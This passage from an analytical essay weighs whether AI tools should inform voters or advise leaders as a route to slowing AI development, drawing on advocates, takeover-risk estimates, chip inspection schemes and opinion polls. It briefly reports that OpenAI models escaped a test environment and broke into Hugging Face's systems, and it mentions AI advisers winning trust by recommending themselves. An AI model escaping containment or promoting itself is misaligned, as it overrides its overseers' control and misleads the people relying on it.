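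Forethought replied sympathetically and suggested tools that help people do much more scenario planning themselves. The reader wondered whether a busy organization would use the time it saved for planning or for something else. This objection is strong in the case of restraint, because a pause would be expensive and its opponents would attack it from the first day. A prime minister who has spent an afternoon playing through a crisis is better prepared to defend a pause than one who has read a summary. An AI game master would be more useful if it made such exercises cheap enough to hold every month than if it replaced them.

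### The few people who decide

The argument for advising leaders directly depends on how concentrated power over AI is. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), describes who holds this power in France. European Union law already covers much of what a national parliament might have decided about AI. The president's office sets the broad direction, including the agenda of an international summit. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute works on and what France should invest in.

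Segerie therefore thinks that talking to the two or three people who matter in the executive is a better use of time than trying to persuade a whole parliament. He thinks briefing members of parliament makes more sense in Britain, where the prime minister comes from the legislature and backbenchers can force the government to act. International bodies such as the G7 are more like France, since there is no world parliament to lobby.

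Executive decisions also matter because of gaps in the law. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military systems or models that a company uses only internally, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with internal use. If Segerie is right about the law, only the executive could step in at that stage.

These few people rarely see public arguments. According to Segerie, most senior policymakers he works with in continental Europe don't treat Twitter as a serious source. CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn posts and found that most likes came from people already in its community, and that only direct messages had reached policymakers. About 70% of its work is private memos and letters, each for one policymaker.

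Segerie gives examples of what this work achieves. The G7's Hiroshima Process sends AI companies a questionnaire and publishes their answers, and CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and what level of risk would be unreasonable. CeSIA also drafted part of a UNESCO report on red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or help people do. The existing draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave. Both results are useful, but neither is close to a decision to slow down.

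The number of people to persuade may also be larger than two or three. In a follow-up essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie argues that a president's opinion is roughly the average of what the president's advisers think, and that a law depends on the officials who draft and enforce it. He aims to persuade the 100 or so people who set direction worldwide and about 1,000 staff, advisers and journalists around them. That group is still far smaller than an electorate, but too large to reach through a handful of private conversations.

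### What an AI adviser could do in the meeting

Segerie describes three ways to behave in a meeting with a policymaker: as a bazooka, a useful assistant or a trusted adviser. The bazooka delivers an urgent message regardless of what the listener needs. This can work in a parliament, where there are hundreds of members to try, but it is risky in an executive, where three or four people matter and they all know each other. The useful assistant finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, perhaps by sending a short note or making an introduction. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the assistant's real concern. By then the assistant has become a trusted adviser, and the official is ready to hear a warning.

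Software is better suited to assisting officials than to bombarding them with messages. Mass messaging would be easy to automate, but officials would soon learn to ignore it. Forethought has sketched automated briefings that would gather the relevant facts for each decision a person faces. Segerie says he often uses his notes to show an official that a measure is politically safe by pointing to another official document that already uses the same wording. A language model could search thousands of documents for that wording in minutes.

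Other parts of the job depend on a person's reputation. CeSIA admires the events that the group AI Safety Connect holds alongside international summits, where policymakers have to listen to researchers speak bluntly about extinction. Segerie reports that some policymakers left shaken. An AI system could draw up the guest list, but ministers come because of who invites them.

It is less clear whether software could become a trusted adviser. A minister who had relied on it for months for budgets and speeches might well ask it about superintelligence. Shulman thinks a publicly trusted AI adviser could also protect politicians from blame, which human advisers can't do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hesitated to pay for vaccines before trials were complete, because a failed purchase would have been embarrassing. If an AI that everyone knew to be reliable had recommended the purchase,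 leaders could have defended it by citing that advice, and would have looked reckless if they ignored the advice. The same could be true of a costly pause in AI development. But the public would have to see the advice, so a confidential briefing would lose much of this benefit.

Segerie is more doubtful, and writes that "we can automate the research, but not the consensus." He expects AI to become excellent at forecasting, but notes that people already ignore warnings from human forecasters with good track records. The best evidence on this point is how leaders responded to warnings about other dangers.

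### Access, correction, candor and scale

Segerie concedes that access to the executive is fragile, because it depends on who holds office and can end with an election. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that political change in the United States has made the safety movement's 2023 approach obsolete. An AI adviser could help a little, because a ministry could keep the system and its past analysis for a new minister to read. But the new minister could also switch it off or replace it with one whose answers were more agreeable, so it would do more to preserve past analysis than to maintain access to the government.

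Private advice also gets no outside criticism, whereas a rival may point out a mistake in a published paper. When only three or four leaders make the decisions, one careless adviser can also make them unwilling to listen to anyone else on the subject.

AI could make the harm from bad advice much worse, because a popular model could give the same mistaken advice to thirty governments, whereas a human adviser might mislead one minister. Forethought worries that powerful tools might steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. It also warns that a mediocre tool could win trust early and keep it after better ones appeared, partly by recommending itself.

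Outsiders can test software in a way they can't test a human adviser. They could put a thousand questions to the model a government uses and publish the answers, without seeing any confidential briefings. Forethought recommends open tools that people can audit, so that they can settle disputes about which tool to trust by inspecting them. Such testing would work less well if the government's version relied on secret information or had different instructions from the one outsiders tested.

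Advisers who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid unwelcome news. Segerie warns that an adviser who never explains the real risks becomes a sycophant. He admits that CeSIA did something similar when it removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. About ten organizations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines, left every specific risk out of a joint submission because they feared officials would otherwise stop reading. CeSIA debated for two weeks whether to sign, then declined and sent its own submission.

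Alfour argues that for a decade this kind of caution has kept the AI safety community from telling politicians plainly about extinction. He also criticizes one of Segerie's main measures of success, how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Officials tend to cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that the adviser has adapted to the government rather than the reverse.

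An AI system has no career to protect and could give every minister the same blunt answer, but the company that sells it has something to lose, especially if the government is a large customer. Leaders may also demand flattery. Shulman imagines an authoritarian regime that optimizes its AI systems to strengthen loyalty to the party. Officials would use the same systems, and future leaders could come to believe things the regime meant only for the public.

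AI would help most with scale. Segerie cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He expects half an hour with a minister's busy chief of staff to achieve almost nothing, and thinks officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from different people. But he estimates that perhaps only five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. Industry has far more access. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies or their representatives and 12 with civil society.

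An AI adviser could talk to all 1,000 people on Segerie's list every day. But repetition persuades people partly because the sources are independent. A minister who hears the same warning from a chief of staff, a foreign counterpart and a briefing tool may think three independent sources agree, when all three got the warning from the same model.

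## The views that the routes need each other or that neither is enough

Segerie thinks insiders need outside help to get results. When a colleague suggested that outside pressure had made it possible for insiders to push at all, he partly agreed. He wrote that English-language coverage that took AI risk seriously had created many opportunities, but someone still had to act on them. On this view, each route supplies something the other lacks. A gloomier view is that the people who could slow AI development mostly understand the danger already, but can't get their rivals to slow down with them.

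### Pressure from outside, proposals from inside

Voters can demand action without caring much which action they get. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. A reader argued in a comment that if AI came to dominate an election, the candidate with the simplest answer would win, and gave a government takeover of the AI companies as an example. That might please people who dislike Silicon Valley, but a government that owned the companies could keep racing.

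Insiders who lack public support may get a good sentence into an official document, but Segerie warns that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient. He values sympathetic members of parliament partly because they give ministers political cover, and a minister who had agreed to delay a popular AI product would need a lot of it.

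AI tools could in principle inform the public and advise leaders at the same time. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team hopes voters, politicians and journalists will all consult successors to today's AI forecasting tools. A president would find it easier to explain an expensive policy to voters who had heard the same forecasts.

In the scenario, though, these advisers become fully effective in the 2030s, after the two governments have made their deal. The deal depends on a wise American president, and Alexander acknowledges that American wisdom is a premise of the story. The scenario therefore illustrates what AI advisers might do for a country that has already chosen restraint, but it gives little reason to think they could bring about that choice.

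### What political will might be worth

Segerie argues in an essay on political will that the world already has more good ideas about AI safety than it uses. He cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would score 59%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has said that about 40 known measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI. If companies lack the time or will to adopt those measures, an AI adviser that comes up with another one would help little.

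Segerie defines political will as how far the people who set, enforce and report on policy have moved from never having discussed a problem to acting on it. He counted 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities. The number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months, but only about three members had proposed laws.

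Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, has tried to estimate the value of more political will. In a post for Redwood, he described several levels of effort and guessed the chance of an AI takeover at each. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. His tentative estimates were about 45% for Plan D and 7% for Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which reduces the estimated difference between the two plans from 38 percentage points to 26.

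*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt helped to write, uses the same letters with its own definitions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) summarizes the options between the two extremes. In Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to buy time. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead on safety, so far fewer people need to agree. There is also a Plan S, a complete shutdown.

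These numbers are one forecaster's judgment. Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, but nobody can yet score a forecast of takeover. A world capable of Plan A would probably also be more careful in other ways, so some of the 26 points may come from that care rather than from the agreement.

Even so, the estimates give a rough idea of how much a campaign could reduce the risk. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the scenario's writers give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. If a campaign raised that chance by 10 percentage points, and the alternative was always Plan D, the overall risk of takeover would fall by 2.6 points on Greenblatt's newer figures (0.1 × 26). That is a lot for one campaign to achieve, but most of the danger would remain. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe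 at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens.

### When understanding isn't what is missing

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

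The leaders of AI labs don't need an AI adviser to tell them what an intelligence explosion is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone loses. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who thought that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd once a person had understood the stakes, yet OpenAI was still racing. If he can't turn that belief into restraint, it is hard to see how a better-informed voter would.

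Skeptics suspect that the companies find this argument convenient. "They could just stop," the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI did briefly pause its training that summer, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that is ahead can pause this briefly without being overtaken, but it might lose its lead during a longer pause.

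The signers may also agree less than their number suggests. They didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Someone can sign such a statement and still think the current pace is acceptable, so better analysis might change some minds inside the companies.

A government can also solve the companies' problem within its own borders. In 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, regardless of what its competitors were doing. But officials are less likely than AI researchers to understand the risks. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had never had a conversation about the most serious ones. The claim that everyone who matters already understands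 is therefore much more plausible for the companies than for the governments that could bind them.

Governments then face the same problem with one another. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. But Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown would not hold China back, because Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. If Kokotajlo is right, an American president could begin without a treaty, and persuading the American government alone would achieve a good deal.

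### Whether AI could help rivals agree

The usual reply to the coordination objection is that AI could also help with coordination, through tools such as Forethought's automated negotiators and arms inspectors. *AI 2040* describes the kind of agreement these tools might support, in which the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centers that both sides could inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

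The monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. If these figures are roughly right, the two governments could make a deal without trusting each other. Most of the work would be ordinary record-keeping and engineering, though AI could speed it up.

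But inspection doesn't give either government a reason to want the deal. Some critics whom Mowshowitz quotes argue that China would refuse to accept second place and the United States would refuse to give up first. If so, even a perfect negotiator couldn't find terms that both would sign. Alexander thinks China might welcome an enforced tie because it is behind, but Washington would be harder to persuade.

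AI advice could still change what each side thinks it would win. As in the earlier example of two governments, a government that came to see racing as dangerous might accept terms it had refused before. Part of what looks like a coordination problem is therefore a disagreement about the danger, which good advice could reduce.

People who disagree about the danger might also agree on what would settle their dispute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests choosing a set of triggers in advance, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of them occurred within a certain time, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Skeptics could accept this because they expect the triggers not to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since AI developers have already passed several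 supposed red lines almost without pausing.

Cooperation could even come before a full understanding of the risk. Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to a complete shutdown.

### Where effort would do the most good

Whether to inform the public or advise leaders depends on how the two routes combine. They are complements if restraint requires both, and substitutes if either is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of sufficient public pressure is 0.6, the chance that leaders are persuaded is 0.1, and success on one route doesn't change the chance of success on the other.

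If restraint requires both routes to succeed, its chance is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If either route is enough, restraint fails only when both routes fail, so its chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64. The table shows how these results change when a campaign adds 0.1 to one of the two starting chances.

| | Restraint requires both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of restraint at the start | 0.06 | 0.64 |
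| Gain from adding 0.1 to the chance of persuading leaders | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gain from adding 0.1 to the chance of sufficient public pressure | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If the routes are complements, strengthening the weaker one helps more, because strong public pressure is wasted while leaders remain unconvinced. If they are substitutes, strengthening the stronger one helps more, because it is already close to succeeding alone. This comparison assumes that adding 0.1 takes the same resources on either route, which may not be true, since a public campaign has to reach millions of people and a campaign to advise leaders perhaps a thousand.

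The assumption that the two routes succeed independently is also doubtful. If Segerie's colleague is right, leaders listen mainly when the public is already pressing them. In the extreme case, leaders are persuaded (a 0.1 chance) only when public pressure is sufficient (a 0.6 chance). The chance of both then rises from 0.06 to 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls from 0.64 to 0.6.

The coordination objection adds another factor. Suppose that, even with a willing public and willing leaders, rival governments have only a 0.1 chance of reaching an agreement that holds. If restraint requires all three, its chance falls to 0.006. Adding 0.1 to the chance of persuading leaders then raises the chance of restraint by only 0.006, a tenth of what it did before, and adding 0.1 to the chance of agreement raises it by the same amount. On those numbers, a better device for inspecting data centers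 could help as much as a better AI adviser for ministers.

Whether restraint requires both routes depends on the kind of restraint. One persuaded chief executive can hold back a model, and a president can sometimes impose a delay of several weeks without much public support. A ten-year pause would have to survive several American elections and a rival power's suspicion, so it would probably need public support, informed leaders and a way to check compliance.

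The choice among the four views therefore depends on facts about people and governments. The public route needs voters who care enough about AI to act, and a political system that responds to them even when wealthy companies object. The advisory route needs leaders who believe unwelcome warnings and respond by slowing down, though alarm might make them race instead. Both routes need AI tools that leave people better informed, not just more confident. Even if all these conditions were met, an international pause would still depend on whether the United States and China would each accept limits that the other could inspect.

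## What polls show about public support for caution

The public route starts from the hope that people who understand AI risk will want restraint. In the United States, 64% of adults already think the country's AI technology is developing too fast, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast." AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll from September 24 to 28, 2026.

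Other pollsters asked similar questions earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from February, and YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in a May poll for *The Economist*. Fox News interviewed registered voters in January. Its article *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the sample, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the voters' answers about the pace of AI.

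| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | US adults | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In Pew's survey, another 16% weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, a higher share than in YouGov's poll. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds, so Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer, and on some questions about a fifth of people choose it. Without that option, many of them would probably have chosen one of the other answers.

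The lowest figure comes from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll for a new organization.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% by August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI became far more capable in those three years.

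### Worry, rules, slowing and cost

People can say that AI is moving too fast without expecting anyone to slow it down. Polls can measure at least four things, including worry about AI, support for some regulation, support for slowing development, and willingness to make sacrifices. Of these, only the last two bear directly on restraint.

The evidence that Americans are worried about AI is very strong. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, which each asked a different question. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, and few were enthusiastic. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

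It is harder to tell how many people expect a catastrophe. In September, pollsters at Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. But someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably be concerned. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, from May 29 to June 3, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

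Support for some regulation is also broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a survey that asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% of 1,330 adults said too little. In June and July, 68% of 1,320 adults did, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, and the difference of about 2.5 points could be due to chance. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) covers a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, in which 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

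However, regulation need not slow AI development. A law requiring political campaigns to label AI-generated ads would satisfy some of these people without forcing any company to delay a model.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, covered both rules for AI in general and restraint in its development. Among Americans, 91% said establishing guardrails for AI was very or somewhat important, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development." Given four options for what US companies should do about the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated.

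So about three-quarters wanted development to slow or stop, but fewer than a third chose the option closest to a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

There is much less evidence about what people would give up for caution. In a 2025 Harris poll for Axios, 77% of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed, even if that led to mistakes (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). That question made the choice easy, because it paired going slowly with getting AI right. In the Fox News poll, 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, but "innovation" is a vague description of what they would give up.

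None of these questions included a specific loss that respondents would bear personally. Pollsters could pose a harder question by asking whether people would still want a pause if it shrank their retirement savings or delayed a cancer drug by three years. Medicine would be a good test, since 57% of people in Annenberg's first wave expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, far more than for any of the other 12 areas in the survey. Many people may also think they would lose nothing if AI slowed down, and those who expect it to take jobs and raise electricity bills might even expect to benefit from a delay.

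### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI and favors regulating it, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. In most questions, respondents had to choose between two policies. The policies included mandatory safety standards, with safeguards against people using AI to create bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Another option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is essentially a pause. A third left AI unregulated and made users responsible for anything illegal.

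| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for a pause was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the higher figure as a rejection of unregulated AI rather than a call for a ban. A campaigner who quoted only the 63% would give the wrong impression.

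Quoting only the 21% would be misleading too. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. This condition is milder than a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems, but it could still lead to a long delay. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when offered no alternative. Strict standards alone could slow development, and many of the 66% who preferred them to a ban may want AI development to be slower as well as safer.

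Opinion on data centers followed the same pattern. When the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, 57% supported a local ban. When the alternative came with safety rules and job protections such as worker retraining, support fell to 38%.

Offering a middle option also changes results. Pew's question about concern and excitement lets people say they feel both equally, and 37% did in June. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans described AI's current impact on society as mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Results are much closer when a question asks about benefits and risks together. In a May survey of 1,000 people, reported in Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks and 37% disagreed.

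### Who answers, and who pays for the poll

Roser compared only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, for example by dialing random phone numbers or mailing random addresses. Roser excluded polls of online panels that anyone can join, such as the AI Policy Institute's, because they can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

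The AI Policy Institute weighted its sample to match the electorate and gave a margin of error of 4.2 points. That margin accounts for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that people who sign up for surveys think differently about AI from those who don't.

Still, the institute's results resemble those from probability samples. In its survey, 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of adults in Pew's. Support for mandatory standards reached at most 78% in the institute's survey, while Quinnipiac, which usually calls random phone numbers, found 86% support for independent standards. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the institute's sample exaggerates support for regulation.

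A sponsor can have more influence through the choice of questions. Before asking about government tests of AI models, the AI Policy Institute (2026) told people that the tests would look for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Support was 59%, the lowest of the eight results on federal oversight, even though mentioning those risks would seem likely to raise it. The institute published its full wording, so readers can check it for slanted questions.

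Results for small groups deserve more caution than the totals. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), the press release for the first wave, reports that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little. Annenberg's full tables, released in August, give 61% for the same question and wave.

### Reasons for doubt

Many Americans don't object to AI in principle. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an online survey of 2,519 adults that University of Wisconsin researchers ran in October 2025. Given the potential benefits, 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, while 34% disagreed. About half (49.5%) disagreed with the statement that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, and about 27% agreed. Most (61%) supported research involving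 AI.

These answers show less opposition to restraint than they seem to. The survey's description of AI included self-driving cars, photo apps that recognize faces and software that recommends films. A person could think it irresponsible to give those up and still want a pause on superintelligence. In the same survey, 59% at least somewhat agreed that AI would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. But the results suggest that a campaign against AI as a whole would lose many people who might support a campaign against one kind of AI.

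Americans also want some of what AI companies promise. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to promote technological innovation. Slightly fewer said the same about competing with China, and about 80% did about keeping AI under human control. In June, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI. Only 12% thought the US was more advanced than China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Voters who believe their country is already behind may be easy to turn against a slowdown.

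International agreements divide the parties more than domestic rules do. In the Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. The AI Policy Institute asked only about coordinating with allies on standards, and even then, only 55% were in favor, with 26% opposed. An international pause would need China's cooperation, so a president who sought one could count on less support than polls about the pace of AI development suggest.

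Public opinion in other countries may not do much to encourage a pause either. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A government faces less public pressure to join a pause if its citizens are looking forward to AI.

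### Bills and jobs before extinction

People can want AI to slow down without voting on the issue. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. While 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, 25% of all voters thought so but didn't put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and made AI a priority, so most of the 6% must have had other reasons for choosing it.

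In the poll for Bores's organization, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. This result is more believable because it was awkward for a group that wants AI to matter in elections.

The Fox News poll in which 77% called AI regulation urgent doesn't contradict this. Fox asked about AI alone, and voters can find many issues urgent at once, so questions that ask voters to rank issues are a better measure of salience.

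One explanation is that the danger still seems remote. Jain argues that it stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, as with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls gave little sign of how much the decision would hurt Republicans. The Argument's pollsters also found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that AI had already affected most. If Jain is right, the issue could quickly become more important to voters after an accident or a wave of layoffs. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that it may take a crisis for that to happen.

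When pollsters ask about particular harms, people usually worry most about everyday ones. In Annenberg's second wave, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Annenberg didn't list extinction, but it came last in the 2025 poll of concerns that Transformer cited.

Fear of unemployment has grown most clearly. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,397 adults, conducted from March 19 to 23, 2026, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year before. Gallup put the figure at 79%, up from 73%. But only 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

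Electricity bills may be an even stronger grievance. In the March poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, and 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. RealClearPolling cites another poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

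Many people express fear of catastrophe when pollsters bring it up, but they often fear what other people will do with AI rather than what AI will do on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who mainly fears criminals with powerful AI might want strict limits on who can use it but no delay in building it.

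### What AI tools could add

If most people already favor caution, an AI tool would add little by telling them that AI is dangerous. It could be more useful in helping them decide what they want done. A voter who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast could ask an AI adviser how a safety standard differs from a pause and what the downsides of each might be. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that such comparisons matter, since support for the same ban changed by 42 points depending on the alternative offered.

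Careful thought might also make opinions steadier. Annenberg measured how well people's answers in the spring predicted their answers in the summer, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and found 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centers. Many people had therefore changed their answers within a few months. Some of that change is noise, such as a person wavering between "somewhat" and "very," but politicians have little reason to take risks for a view that voters may not hold by the next election.

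Better understanding could weaken support for restraint as well as strengthen it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything, which seems to favor informing the public. But in Annenberg's second wave, only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month.

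Neither comparison establishes causation. People who already like AI may use it more, and people who already worry about it may read more about it. The pattern is reversed across countries, where *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful. Even among Annenberg's heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so regular use seems compatible with wanting more rules.

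Low trust is a bigger obstacle for Goldhaber's argument, which depends on people trusting their AI advisers. Half of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. In September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Many people also doubt that anyone in government will act on their concerns. Two-thirds of Americans in a CBS News poll thought government policy probably or certainly wouldn't ensure that AI was used appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own, and that he could do nothing to control it. An adviser could show him which bills were before Congress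 and how his senators had voted on them. It could honestly encourage him to call their offices only if the calls had some chance of mattering.

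## How far policy follows public opinion

A call to a senator's office matters only if senators take some account of what voters want. Early research found that federal policy agreed with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time, but this doesn't show that public opinion influenced policy. For example, a governor might build a bridge because a steel company asked for it, while most residents happen to want one too. The policy would match public opinion even though the residents hadn't affected the decision.

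### The finding that average citizens have almost no influence

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to determine whether policy matches people's preferences because of their influence or by coincidence. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favored a particular change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants then searched news reports and government records to find out whether each change happened within four years.

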